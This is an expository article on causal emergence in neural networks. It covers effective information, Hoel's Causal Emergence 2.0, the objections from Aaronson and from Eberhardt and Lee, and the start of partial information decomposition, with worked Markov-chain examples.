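# Causal emergence in neural networks: how it is defined, detected and forecast

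## What micro and macro mean in a neural network

Causal emergence is the claim that a few large-scale variables can capture a system's causal structure or predict its behavior better than a detailed description of its parts. The idea developed in the study of complex systems such as brains and markets. Researchers now also apply it to artificial neural networks, which consist of simple numerical units joined by adjustable weights.

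Emergence on its own is a weaker notion than causal emergence. *Emergence*, by the physicist McKenzie (2025), defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, as solid gold is shiny and a gold atom is not. Almost anything passes that test, including the average activity of a layer in a network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* adds a tension between dependence and autonomy. A tornado depends on the dust and air in it, yet a person can understand tornadoes fairly well without knowing any particle physics. Causal emergence is an attempt to measure this autonomy, or at least to test for it strictly.

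### The vocabulary, on two units

The micro-state of a network is the state of every unit in it. A network of two units, A and B, each either off (0) or on (1), has four possible micro-states. For example, 01 means A is off and B is on. A macro variable is a quantity computed from the micro-state that has fewer possible values. In this example, the macro variable is whether both units are on. The coarse-graining is the map from micro-states to values of the macro variable. It sends 00, 01 and 10 to "not both" and 11 to "both".

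The micro-state determines the macro variable, so the macro variable cannot change unless the micro-state does. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. The macro variable need not determine the micro-state, since the value "not both" is compatible with three micro-states. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) use a statistical version, in which a feature supervenes on a system if it adds nothing to the prediction of later states once the complete present state is known. This version also allows features that an observer measures with some noise.

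The network changes in steps. If both units are on, they stay on. Otherwise the network moves at random to 00, 01 or 10. The next state depends only on the present state, so the network is a Markov chain. The table of its transition probabilities is called the transition matrix.

| From \ to | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 01 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
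| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row shows how likely each next state is, given one present state. Coarse-graining leaves two rows, in which "not both" always leads to "not both" and "both" always leads to "both". This removes the randomness from the description without changing the network.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, as H = −Σ p log₂ p. The state that follows 00 has an entropy of log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, and the state that follows 11 has an entropy of zero. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable lowers the entropy of another. If the network starts in each of its four states equally often, the next state has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the present state lowers that to 1.19 bits on average, so the present and next states share 0.81 bits of mutual information.

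Mutual information measures association, which does not establish causation. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) follows Judea Pearl in placing intervention a level above association. An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, whereas an observer only records its value. In a neural network, this means overwriting an activation in the middle of a computation. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) illustrates the difference with a unit that copies its own value forward forever. If the unit starts at 1 every time, an observer sees no variation and so measures zero bits. An experimenter who sets it to 0 and to 1 equally often measures one bit, because each value is both necessary and sufficient for its successor.

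How to intervene on a macro variable is less obvious, because any actual change has to be made to the units. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) follows a common convention of setting a macro variable to a value by picking at random, with equal probability, among the micro-states that share that value. Setting "not both" then means picking 00, 01 or 10 with probability 1/3 each. In the toy network, these three states have identical rows, so changing their probabilities would not change the intervention's effect. In a real network, the grouped states usually behave somewhat differently, so the effect depends on the probabilities used.

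### What counts as a part

The micro-state of a network is usually the activations of all its units, but a researcher may instead choose whole layers as the parts, or the attention heads of a transformer, the architecture of most current language models. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text. Candidate macro variables include the mean activity of a layer, the position of the activations along one direction, and the cluster an activation pattern falls into. Liu and Zhang (2026) stress in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that micro and macro are levels of description, not physical sizes, so a layer can be a part in one study and the whole system in another.

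In the theory of Rosas and colleagues, emergence is always relative to a given division into parts, so whether a feature counts as emergent can depend on how the network is divided. For example, in a network of two units, A and B, the macro variable could be parity, meaning whether the number of active units is even or odd. Neither A nor B alone determines the parity, so parity is a candidate for emergence. One can also describe the same network by the value of A and the parity. This pair carries exactly the same information as A and B, but parity is now one of the parts, and the theory rules out emergence for any feature that a single part determines. This is a practical concern for neural networks because researchers often re-express activations in new coordinates.

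The level of detail matters just as much in work on circuits, the sub-networks that researchers extract to explain particular behaviours. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares evaluating a circuit by its individual connections (edges) with evaluating it more coarsely, by the sources of those edges. The coarser evaluation makes many functionally equivalent sets of edges look like a single faithful circuit. The paper draws a parallel with causal emergence, but argues that losing detail, which helps in finding the scale with the most effective causal relations, is misleading when the question is whether the extracted circuit is the only one.

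### Three kinds of time

Most of the definitions compare a state with a later state, and a neural network offers three different meanings of "later".

A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself, using the same weights at each step to compute the activations at step t + 1 from those at step t. This makes it the closest match to the Markov chain above, which also applies one transition rule repeatedly. Standard causal graphs do not allow loops, but Yuan and colleagues describe the usual fix, which is to give every variable a separate copy at each time step. A transformer has no such loop within one computation, but it has a similar one when it writes text, because each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces becomes part of its next input.

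A forward pass, the computation that turns one input into one output, runs from layer to layer. Each layer normally has its own weights and sometimes its own number of units, so the transition rule changes at every step. A macro variable defined for one layer therefore has no meaning at the next until someone specifies how to compute it there.

When time is measured in training steps, the state is the weights, plus any running averages the learning algorithm keeps, rather than the activations. The rule of change is the learning algorithm, which adjusts the weights to reduce the error on successive batches of data.

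A result on one of these axes implies nothing about the others. Suppose a recurrent network has two layers, each of which swaps the values of A and B. A full recurrent step returns both values to where they started, so A predicts its own future perfectly. Across a single layer, A's new value is B's old one, so if the two are independent, A does not predict its own future at all. The results are opposite even though the weights and activations are the same in both cases. Measuring a finished network's activations also cannot recover how training went, because the final weights fix everything the network does with a given input, and many different training histories can end in the same weights. Once the weights are frozen, the network has no training dynamics left, but its activations may still change from step to step.

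A researcher may compute a measure of emergence on the activations of successive checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and plot it against the training step. The curve shows how emergence across layers, or across recurrent steps, changes as the network learns. It is easy to misread as a measure of emergence in the training process itself. Measuring that would require a macro variable of the weights and a test of how well that variable accounts for its own later values.

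### Where the uncertainty comes from

The two-unit network was defined to be random, but a trained network gives the same activations whenever the input and weights are the same, apart from small numerical differences between machines. The measures still need probabilities, so these must come from another source.

The probabilities come mostly from the inputs. The same activation in one unit or head is followed by different results on different inputs, because the rest of the network also varies. If the inputs change from news articles to computer code, all the probabilities shift.

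Binning, which sorts continuous activations into a few classes, is a second source of uncertainty. For example, a unit's activation might grow by 0.2 at every step and count as "low" below 0.5 and "high" from 0.5 upwards. An activation of 0.1 becomes 0.3 and stays low, while 0.4 becomes 0.6 and turns high. If activations in the low class are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, "low" leads to "low" with probability 0.6 and to "high" with probability 0.4. Binning therefore makes a deterministic rule look noisy, and a different boundary would give different probabilities. Some researchers instead add random noise to the activations, and the size of the noise then determines which activation patterns count as distinguishable.

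Studies that use mutual information can hardly avoid one or the other, because the mutual information of a deterministic map between continuous variables is typically infinite. On a finite test set of n equally likely inputs, all with different activation patterns, it equals log₂ n, which depends only on the size of the test set.

In ordinary use, real chance enters only when outputs are sampled. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. The draw happens after each forward pass, so it adds no randomness within the pass.

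In Hoel's theory, the macro level gains by reducing uncertainty, so the gain vanishes when the micro level is perfectly deterministic and no two causes share an effect. A network without noise is deterministic, but many common units output zero for every negative input, so different causes do share effects and some room for a gain remains. Hoel answers the suspicion that all uncertainty is mere ignorance by arguing that a model without any would have to span the whole universe, leaving no outside from which to intervene. This argument does not apply to neural networks, because an experimenter can write down a network's complete rule, run it without noise, and still intervene on it from outside. When a study reports causal emergence in a network, it is therefore fair to check whether the macro variable outperformed the network itself or only a version to which the researcher had added uncertainty.

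### What is left for the macro variable to cause

If the micro-state fixes both the macro variable and what happens next, the macro variable seems to have no causal role. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into the exclusion argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version starts from five premises. The first four are that emergent features depend on base features, are real, have effects, and are distinct from their bases. The fifth is that every lower-level physical effect has a purely lower-level physical cause.

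Suppose that an emergent feature E causes another, E\*. E rests on a base state P, and E\* rests on P\*. By the last premise, P\* has a lower-level cause, plausibly P. But P\* guarantees E\*, so P also causes E\* by causing P\*. E\* then has two distinct causes, E and P, each sufficient on its own, like a target hit at the same moment by two stones thrown independently. This may happen occasionally, but Kim finds it incredible that it would happen with every macro-level effect. He therefore gives up the premise of distinctness and concludes that the emergent feature is nothing but its base.

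The argument was originally about minds, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* notes that it threatens any property that different physical states can realise, including biological and geological ones. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the argument is flawed, since nobody doubts that such properties are causes. Others reply that the problem was always to explain *how* they could be causes, which more examples do not do.

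One way out is to deny the last premise and hold that wholes have fundamentally new powers, which is called strong emergence. Weak emergence keeps the premise. The philosopher Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, distinguishes the two by whether they are compatible with physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical; weak emergence is and strong emergence is not. Any emergence in a neural network must be weak, because each activation is computed only by arithmetic on inputs, weights and earlier activations. Mark Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* gives a well-known account of weak emergence, presented as an explication of the notion that complexity science uses. On this account, a feature is weakly emergent if it follows from the micro-level facts, but only by working through them step by step. Large networks easily meet this condition,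 since the usual way to learn what one will output is to run it, so the label does little to distinguish one macro variable from another.

Rosas and colleagues present their definition as a treatment of the paradoxical side of strong emergence, and they speak of irreducible causal power, yet their features all supervene on the micro-state. "Irreducible" here means that the parts taken separately do not supply the information, although the complete micro-state always does.

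Defenders of weak emergence have mostly replied to Kim by asking what makes a difference to an effect. Hoel's example is a thermostat that reads 20°C. The exact arrangement of the air molecules in the room is sufficient to predict the reading but not necessary for it, because many other arrangements would have produced the same reading, whereas the temperature was necessary. A follower of Kim can accept this and still insist that "temperature" is just a name for a large class of arrangements, and that the individual arrangement does the causing. *Emergence as the conversion of information* describes the corresponding null hypothesis of reductionism, on which macro descriptions are compressions that are useful to people with limited computers but have no causal power of their own. Hoel's example doesn't refute that position, but it shifts the question from which level really produces the effect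 to which description has the tighter link between cause and effect, which can be measured.

There are four main criteria for judging a macro variable. The first is that it has stronger causal relations than the micro-state, meaning less uncertainty between causes and effects, which effective information (EI) measures. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* illustrates this with a gas, whose molecules have to be described with probabilities while its pressure and temperature obey short, exact equations. The second is irreducible self-prediction, where the macro variable carries information about the future that the parts do not carry separately. The quantity Psi is a practical test for this. The third is closure, which requires that the micro-state add nothing about the macro variable's own future once the macro variable is known. The fourth is consistency under intervention, the core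 of causal abstraction, which requires that an intervention on the simple model and the matching intervention on the network have matching effects.

These are different claims, and Liu and Zhang point out that quantitative criteria of emergence can rank the same system differently. Stronger causal relations and irreducible self-prediction both mean that the macro variable offers something extra. Closure and consistency mean that it is adequate, but even a trivial variable can be adequate. Lumping all micro-states into one gives a variable that predicts its own future perfectly because it never changes. Hoel therefore objects that closure picks out valid descriptions without showing that they contribute anything. The objection is sound, but someone who wants to replace a network with a simpler model may care more that the model is right than that it improves on the original.

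Machine-learning researchers usually use "emergent abilities" to mean skills, such as arithmetic, that appear suddenly as models grow or as training goes on, and none of the four is emergent in this sense. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless list these abilities among their opening examples of emergence, next to the first living cell. An emergent ability is a jump in a test score between a smaller and a larger model, or between two points in training, and researchers dispute how many of the jumps are real. Causal emergence is a relation between two descriptions of the same network. Some philosophical accounts of emergence also involve sudden change, in which a small change in a control parameter produces qualitatively new behaviour, but McKenzie counts discontinuity among the features that nobody has shown to be necessary or sufficient for emergence. A network can have a closed macro variable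 throughout training without any skill appearing abruptly, and a skill can appear abruptly while no macro variable gains on the units, so experiments are needed to find out whether the two go together in practice.

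## Effective information: when the coarser description has the stronger causal relations

Effective information (EI) measures how reliably and distinctively a system's states lead to their effects. Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced it in 2003 to assess the causal influence of one part of a system on another. In 2013 Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi applied it to whole systems at different levels of detail and found that a coarse description sometimes has higher EI than the detailed one. They called this causal emergence. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), Hoel restates the definitions and defends them with an argument from information theory.

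### How the measure works

To calculate EI, an experimenter sets the system to each of its n states equally often and records what comes next. The effect of a state is the probability distribution over the next states, which is the state's row in the transition matrix. Averaging all the rows gives the average effect. Then

EI = H(average effect) − average H(effect)

where H is entropy. H(average effect) is large when the system as a whole can end up in many places. Average H(effect) is large when a single starting state leaves the outcome uncertain. The difference is the mutual information between the intervention and its result.

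A four-state chain that runs through its states in a fixed cycle has an EI of 2 bits, the maximum for four states, because each intervention leads with certainty to a different state. EI is zero if every state can lead to any state with equal probability, or if every state leads to the same one, because in both cases the choice of intervention has no effect on what happens next.

The two-unit network with states 00, 01, 10 and 11 falls in between. With the states numbered 1 to 4, states 1, 2 and 3 move at random among themselves and state 4 stays put. The network's EI is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits, the mutual information already calculated for equally likely starting states. EI is also the average, over the four states, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another) of each state's effect from the average effect. This divergence is 2 bits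 for state 4 and only 0.42 bits for each of the others, so state 4 contributes most of the EI.

Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 gives a macro chain with two states, each of which always leads to itself. The average effect has an entropy of 1 bit and there is no uncertainty to subtract, so EI is 1 bit, which is 0.19 bits higher than for the micro chain.

Hoel splits EI into two properties that explain such gains:

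determinism = 1 − average H(effect) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(average effect) / log₂ n

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

Determinism is 1 when every state has a single certain effect, and 0 when the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is 0 when the effects spread evenly over all the states, and 1 when every state leads to the same one. Hoel calls determinism minus degeneracy the effectiveness, and he calls log₂ n the size. Among mechanisms with an effectiveness of 1, those with more settings control more and so have a higher EI. For example, a switch that turns a bulb on and off has an EI of 1 bit, while a dial with 256 positions that sets 256 levels of brightness has 8 bits.

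Grouping states always reduces size, so EI rises only if effectiveness grows by a larger factor than size shrinks. In the two-unit network, size halves and effectiveness more than doubles, from 0.41 to 1, so EI rises.

| Chain | Description | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effectiveness | Size | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | four states | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Random | {1,2,3} and 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
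| Deterministic | four states | 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Deterministic | {1,2,3} and 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The deterministic chain in the table contains no randomness. States 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, and state 4 stays put, so someone who finds the system in state 1 cannot tell which of three states came before. Grouping removes that ambiguity and produces the same gain of 0.19 bits. Hoel's own example of this kind is a network of six logic gates, each of which switches on only if both its inputs are on. Its EI rises from 2.43 bits to 3 bits under the best grouping, and both figures are three times those for the deterministic chain. A neural network without noise can gain EI only by removing this kind of ambiguity about earlier states.

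If a system is deterministic and invertible, so that no two states share a successor, grouping its states cannot increase EI. Each of its n states leads with certainty to a different successor, so its EI is log₂ n, while a grouping into fewer states, m, can reach at most log₂ m. A noise-free network that never sends two micro-states to the same successor would therefore show no causal emergence in this sense, whatever it had learned. Hoel accepts this limit and regards it as an open question whether fundamental physics is deterministic and invertible. He adds that the theory would still help to pick a scale in systems whose lowest observable level is noisy.

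### The choice of interventions

The two levels differ in how often the experimenter sets each state, as well as in how they describe the system. At the micro level, the experimenter sets each of the four states a quarter of the time. At the macro level, the experimenter sets the group "1, 2 or 3" half of the time and state 4 the other half. Hoel sets the group by picking evenly among its members, so the macro experiment sets the four micro-states with probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. State 4, which has the most distinctive effect, therefore comes up twice as often as in the micro experiment.

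The macro level's gain disappears if the micro calculation uses the macro experiment's probabilities. In the random chain, the average effect then has the same probabilities as the interventions, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, with an entropy of 1.79 bits. Half of the interventions leave 1.58 bits of uncertainty and half leave none, for an average of 0.79. Subtracting this from the entropy gives 1 bit, the same as at the macro level. In the deterministic chain, the system ends in state 1 half of the time and in state 4 half of the time, and each intervention has only one possible outcome, so the micro level again carries 1 bit.

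The two descriptions carry equal information whenever they describe the same experiment, including when the experiments are matched the other way. If each micro-state comes up a quarter of the time, the group comes up three quarters of the time, and both levels carry 0.81 bits.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection in 2017 in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, using a deterministic chain of eight states in which seven lead to state 1 and the eighth leads to itself. EI is 0.54 bits for the eight states and 1 bit for the two groups, a difference he calls "a normalization issue". Once the two distributions agree, he argues, knowing the micro-state must predict the future at least as well as knowing the macro-state, because the macro-state can be worked out from the micro-state. The corresponding theorem in information theory is the data processing inequality,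 by which processing a variable cannot increase the information it carries about something else.

The theorem also shows that any net gain in EI must come from a change in how often the experimenter sets each micro-state. Moving from the micro to the macro calculation changes these frequencies, which can raise or lower the mutual information, and discards detail, which can never raise it. If all the groups contain the same number of states, the frequencies do not change, and EI cannot rise.

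The effect becomes extreme in larger versions of the random chain. Suppose that all states but one move at random among themselves and the last one stays put. The macro level always has 1 bit, but with 1,000 states the micro level has only about 0.01 bits. Hoel presents this as evidence that the macro level can stay the same while the EI of the micro level approaches zero. But the micro level's EI shrinks because the experimenter tries the one unusual state in a smaller share of the trials, only once in 1,000 when there are 1,000 equally likely settings.

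Hoel also allows macro models that leave states out instead of grouping them. In one of his examples, six of eight states lead to any state at random, and the other two always lead back to themselves. The full model has an EI of 0.63 bits, while a model of only the two stable states has 1 bit, which he also counts as causal emergence. In the smaller model, the experimenter no longer sets the system to the six noisy states. The model describes the two stable states well, but its higher EI doesn't describe how the other six behave.

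Any algorithm that searches for a grouping by maximising EI has the same dependence. In a neural network, uniform interventions would also be mostly activation patterns that no input produces, so a high score could reflect behaviour that the network never shows in use.

### The defence from channel capacity

Hoel's main reply is that the change in frequencies makes causal emergence possible, and that information theory already has an established version of it. Claude Shannon described a communication channel by the probability of each output given each input. The amount of information that gets through depends on how often the sender uses each input, and the channel's capacity is the largest amount that any choice of frequencies achieves. A transition matrix has the same form as a channel, with interventions as inputs and effects as outputs. Hoel therefore treats a macro description as a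 code, which uses a channel's inputs selectively to work around its noise.

He illustrates this with the random chain. A sender who treats all four states as separate signals transmits two binary digits per step, but states 1, 2 and 3 get scrambled on the way, so a twelve-digit message takes six steps and probably arrives with several errors. If the sender distinguishes only between the group and state 4, the same message takes twelve steps, at one digit per step, and arrives without errors. This macro description reaches the channel's capacity of one bit per step.

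Hoel uses the same idea to explain why emergence is impossible in symmetric channels. A channel is symmetric if its rows contain the same probabilities in different orders, and so do its columns. Uniform frequencies are already the best choice for such a channel, so no grouping can improve on the micro level.

The analogy is mathematically sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Hoel draws. The capacity is a property of the micro-level channel. A sender can keep track of all four states, use them with frequencies 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, and transmit the full 1 bit. Hoel notes that what a macro model can achieve never exceeds the channel capacity and may fall short of it. So a good macro description identifies an efficient set of interventions, but the detailed description gives no less information when the experimenter applies the same set.

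Hoel defends giving macro-level frequencies special standing by arguing that nature may itself drive a system with a distribution that corresponds to some macro level. Aaronson responds that nature could just as well supply many other distributions. Which distribution a particular system receives is an empirical question, and for a neural network one can partly answer it by recording how often ordinary inputs produce each macro-state.

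Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, adds an argument from scientific practice. Someone testing whether a switch controls a light tries "up" and "down" equally often, without weighting each position by the number of atomic arrangements that realise it. This is a good reason to intervene evenly on a macro variable when the aim is to learn about that variable, but it does not settle how to compare the variable with its own micro-states, which is what Aaronson's objection concerns. In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel attributes the criticism to a misunderstanding of the theory. Aaronson read a five-page response from Hoel and still held that the macro distribution should come from the micro one.

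The philosopher Joe Dewhurst takes a position between the two in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020). He concludes that EI supports only an epistemic form of causal emergence, meaning that the gain is in what investigators can learn from their interventions, not in the system's causal power. The calculations above fit this reading well. An investigator who can perform only a limited number of experiments learns more per experiment by switching between the group and state 4 than by trying all four states evenly, and a reductionist has no reason to deny this advantage.

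### Other measures of causation

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, tested whether the gain is specific to EI by looking for it in a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. For example, the philosopher Ellery Eells's measure is the probability of an effect when the cause occurs minus its probability when the cause does not. The psychologist Patricia Cheng's measure rescales this difference.

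Comolatti and Hoel used a Markov chain whose 16 states form two groups. At the macro level, each group always leads to the other. At the micro level, they varied how random the transitions were and how much the effects of different states overlapped. They chose interventions uniformly, according to how often the system visits each state when left alone, or only from states similar to the current one. They favour the last method because uniform interventions can give absurd results. For example, a friend promises to water a plant but doesn't, and it dies. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, so counting all possibilities equally makes her as much to blame as the friend.

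All the measures except one showed causal emergence under some conditions, most strongly when the micro level was noisy and its states had overlapping effects. The exception was overall EI calculated with the system's own state frequencies. This is Aaronson's case, since the frequency of a macro-state is then the sum of the frequencies of its micro-states. Comolatti and Hoel acknowledge the exception but reply that individual transitions could still carry more information at the macro level even when the average was not higher, and that mutual information is not traditionally a measure of causation.

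The result shows that emergence in this broad sense doesn't depend on uniform interventions. But the agreement among the measures is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Comolatti and Hoel themselves point out that almost all of the measures combine the same two ingredients, and that some are identical. Judea Pearl's three measures match those of Eells, Cheng and the philosopher David Lewis. If grouping states improves the ingredients, all the measures built from them will tend to improve together, so the dozen results are far from independent.

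### Groups whose members behave differently

A separate criticism is that maximising EI can merge states with different effects, as well as states with identical rows, such as 1, 2 and 3 in the random chain, which it is natural to treat as one. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that interventions on the resulting macro variables are ambiguous, and that the answer depends on the order in which one simplifies the system.

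A chain with three states, x, y and z, shows both problems. From x, the chain always moves to y. At y, it stays with probability 0.8 and moves to z with probability 0.2. Once it reaches z, it stays there. EI is 0.73 bits for the three states and 0.76 bits for the best grouping, which combines x and y.

The macro model then predicts that the group {x,y} leads to z with probability 0.1, which is the average of the probabilities from x (0) and y (0.2). An experimenter who sets the system to "x or y" will therefore get different results depending on which of the two states they used. Total cholesterol is a similar variable, because the effect of raising it depends on how much of the increase is LDL and how much is HDL.

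The second problem appears over two time steps. Grouping the states first and then running the macro model for two steps gives a probability of 0.19 that the group leads to z, while running the detailed chain for two steps and then grouping gives 0.28. The results differ because the system can no longer be in x after one step, but the macro model is still based on an even mix of x and y. Eberhardt and Lee describe this by saying that marginalisation (here, leaving out the intermediate time step) and abstraction fail to commute, and they argue that any account of causation at several scales should avoid both problems.

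This criticism applies whether or not uniform interventions are legitimate. Someone who accepts Hoel's defence could still end up with a macro variable that has a high EI but makes wrong predictions after two steps. For a given grouping, both problems disappear if members of the same group all have the same probability of moving to any particular group, but EI does not require this.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

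Hoel has since replaced EI as the basis of the theory. In *Now published*, a post introducing the new version, he concedes that the original mathematics had "holes and flaws" and singles out EI. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, he names two problems with the old theory. It needed an assumption about uniform interventions to detect emergence, which he argues should not be necessary, and it identified only one best scale, although systems such as brains and computers seem to work at several.

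The new theory starts from sufficiency and necessity, which most of the measures share. The sufficiency of a cause c for an effect e is the probability of e given c. The necessity of c for e is 1 minus the probability of e when some other state occurs instead of c. Hoel averages each over all the transitions in the system, adds the two averages and subtracts 1, which gives a score of 1 when every cause is both sufficient and necessary for its effect.

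He also uses a second version of the score, in which determinism replaces sufficiency and specificity replaces necessity. Specificity is 1 minus degeneracy. The score is then

determinism + specificity − 1

which is the same as effectiveness, or EI divided by log₂ n. In this version, the new measure is therefore the old one without the factor for size.

Hoel follows a path of successive coarse-grainings, each of which merges states from the one before, and records the gain in the score at each step rather than jumping to the best grouping. For the random chain, one path merges states 1 and 2, then adds state 3 to that group.

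| Description | Sufficiency + necessity − 1 | Determinism | Specificity | Determinism + specificity − 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.41 | – |
| {1,2}, 3, 4 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| {1,2,3}, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The total gain of 0.59 is the amount of causal emergence along the path. This gain can never exceed 1 minus the micro level's score, so one can calculate an upper limit before trying any groupings. The deterministic chain has the same scores of 0.41, 0.58 and 1.00, but its gain comes from specificity, because determinism stays at 1. An invertible deterministic system already scores 1 at the micro level, so no grouping can raise its score.

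To choose a path, Hoel first finds the description with the highest score, taking the most detailed one if there is a tie. He then takes the longest path that leads to it. Each step along the path must pass a consistency test, in which he starts the micro and macro chains from matching states and compares their predictions over the next five time steps. He discards the grouping if the predictions differ at all.

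Hoel also defines emergent complexity, which measures how widely the gains are spread across the steps of the path. It is the entropy of the steps' shares of the total gain, so a low value means that one step accounts for nearly all of it. In the random chain the shares are 0.29 and 0.71, which gives an emergent complexity of 0.87 bits, out of a possible 1 bit for two steps. Hoel's *Causal Emergence 2.0* compares two eight-state chains that both end in two groups of four. In the first, the members of each group are interchangeable, most of the gain comes at the last step, and emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second, one member of each group behaves differently from the rest, so intermediate groupings also contribute, and emergent complexity is 2.07 bits.

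### Which objections the new version meets

Dropping the size factor makes it possible to detect cases of causal emergence that EI misses. Suppose a chain has two blocks of four states, and each state leads to each member of its own block with probability 1/4. EI is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two blocks, and it could not have risen because the blocks are equal in size. The score without the size factor rises from 0.33 to 1.

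The theory also no longer depends on mismatched interventions. In one of Hoel's examples, both levels use the frequencies that the system produces by itself, and the score is still higher at the macro level. The random chain gives the same result under Aaronson's condition. When its micro-states have probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, both levels carry 1 bit, but determinism plus specificity minus 1 rises from 0.5 at the micro level to 1 at the macro level.

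Only the divisor differs between the two levels, though. Both descriptions carry 1 bit about the future. The micro description has four states and could carry up to 2 bits, so it scores 0.5, while the macro description could carry at most 1 bit, so it scores 1. The score measures how much of a description's capacity the system uses. A reductionist can accept all of these numbers and say that the macro description is an efficient summary, which is close to what Dewhurst says about EI.

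The version with sufficiency and necessity has no such divisor, and its score also rises, from 0.6 to 1 under the same matched interventions. Part of this gain arises because the macro effect is easier to produce. At the micro level, state 1 is a poor cause because it does not determine whether state 1, 2 or 3 comes next. At the macro level, the effect is only that one of the three comes next, and state 1 alone guarantees that as well as the group does.

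The macro level has a better claim to necessity. Being in the group of states 1, 2 and 3 is necessary for the system to remain in that group, but being in state 1 is not, since states 2 and 3 would have had the same result. The new theory makes the intuition behind Hoel's thermostat example precise. It does not show that the group does something its members do not do, so it does not answer Kim's exclusion argument. It does soften one odd consequence of the old theory, in which the scale with the highest EI displaced all the others, including the micro level. In the new version, the micro level keeps its own contribution and the coarser descriptions add to it.

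The consistency test answers Eberhardt and Lee's criticism, at least for the groupings that pass it. The chain with states x, y and z would fail the test, because the two levels give different predictions of how soon the system reaches z. This part of the answer has not lasted as well as the rest.

### From one path to all groupings

A single path leaves out most of the possible descriptions of a system. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, and eight in 4,140. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the theory to all of these groupings. They score each grouping as determinism plus specificity minus 1, then subtract the highest score among the more detailed groupings that can be turned into it by merging states. The difference is the grouping's contribution. Groupings with a positive contribution form what they call the emergent hierarchy.

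In the random chain, the micro level contributes 0.41. The three ways of merging two of the states 1, 2 and 3 contribute 0.17 each, and merging all three contributes a further 0.42. Every other grouping that keeps at least two states apart contributes nothing. The contributions add up to about 1.35, although no description can score more than 1, because much the same improvement is counted once for each of the three partial mergers. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the contributions do not generally add up to the maximum score and mention methods that might fix this.

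Jansma and Hoel's first example has five states: one source, two states that form a cycle, and two sinks where the system ends up. Only five of the 52 possible groupings contribute. The largest contribution comes from grouping the states into source, cycle and sinks, which is how a person would probably describe the system. They then build larger chains from growing networks, in which new nodes are more likely to connect to nodes that already have many connections. When this tendency is weak, most of the contributions come from detailed descriptions, and when it is strong, they come from very coarse ones. Emergent complexity peaks in between, near the strength that produces scale-free networks. Jansma and Hoel also construct systems in which a single macro description makes the only contribution above the micro level, so the theory can be used to design systems as well as analyze them.

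Jansma and Hoel write that earlier mathematical criticisms no longer apply to the new version. This is fair for the criticism about dependence on uniform interventions, but they also drop the consistency test. They say this made no significant difference to their results, without showing the data. Without the test, grouping x with y is allowed again, and its score of 0.76, compared with 0.46 for the three separate states, makes it look like a substantial contribution even though its two-step prediction is still wrong. Anyone who applies the extended method to a new system would do well to restore the test.

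Both papers also assume that the experimenter knows the complete transition matrix. Hoel suggests neural networks as a possible application, for interpretability and AI safety, and cites earlier work that measured EI in networks as they learned. Neither paper analyses a neural network, and the largest chains in *Engineering Emergence* have 40 states, fewer than the 64 states of six binary units. A layer of 100 binary units has about 10³⁰ states. For their larger chains, Jansma and Hoel use a search that repeatedly makes the most promising mergers, which avoids checking every grouping but still requires the full matrix. For a network of realistic size, a researcher would first have to reduce the activations to a manageable number of states, and that reduction is already a coarse-graining, chosen before the theory is applied.

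## Comparing a macro variable with the sum of its parts

A macro variable cannot carry more information about the future than the complete micro-state when both describe the same experiment. Rosas and colleagues therefore compare the macro variable with each part of the system separately. They call a macro variable causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries.

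### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The definition relies on partial information decomposition (PID), a method that Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010 for dividing up the information that several sources carry about a target. For two sources, A and B, and a target Y, the decomposition has four terms:

I(A,B;Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either of two sources, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a person's two eyes. Colour is redundant because it is visible with either eye closed, while the depth that comes from combining the two views is synergistic.

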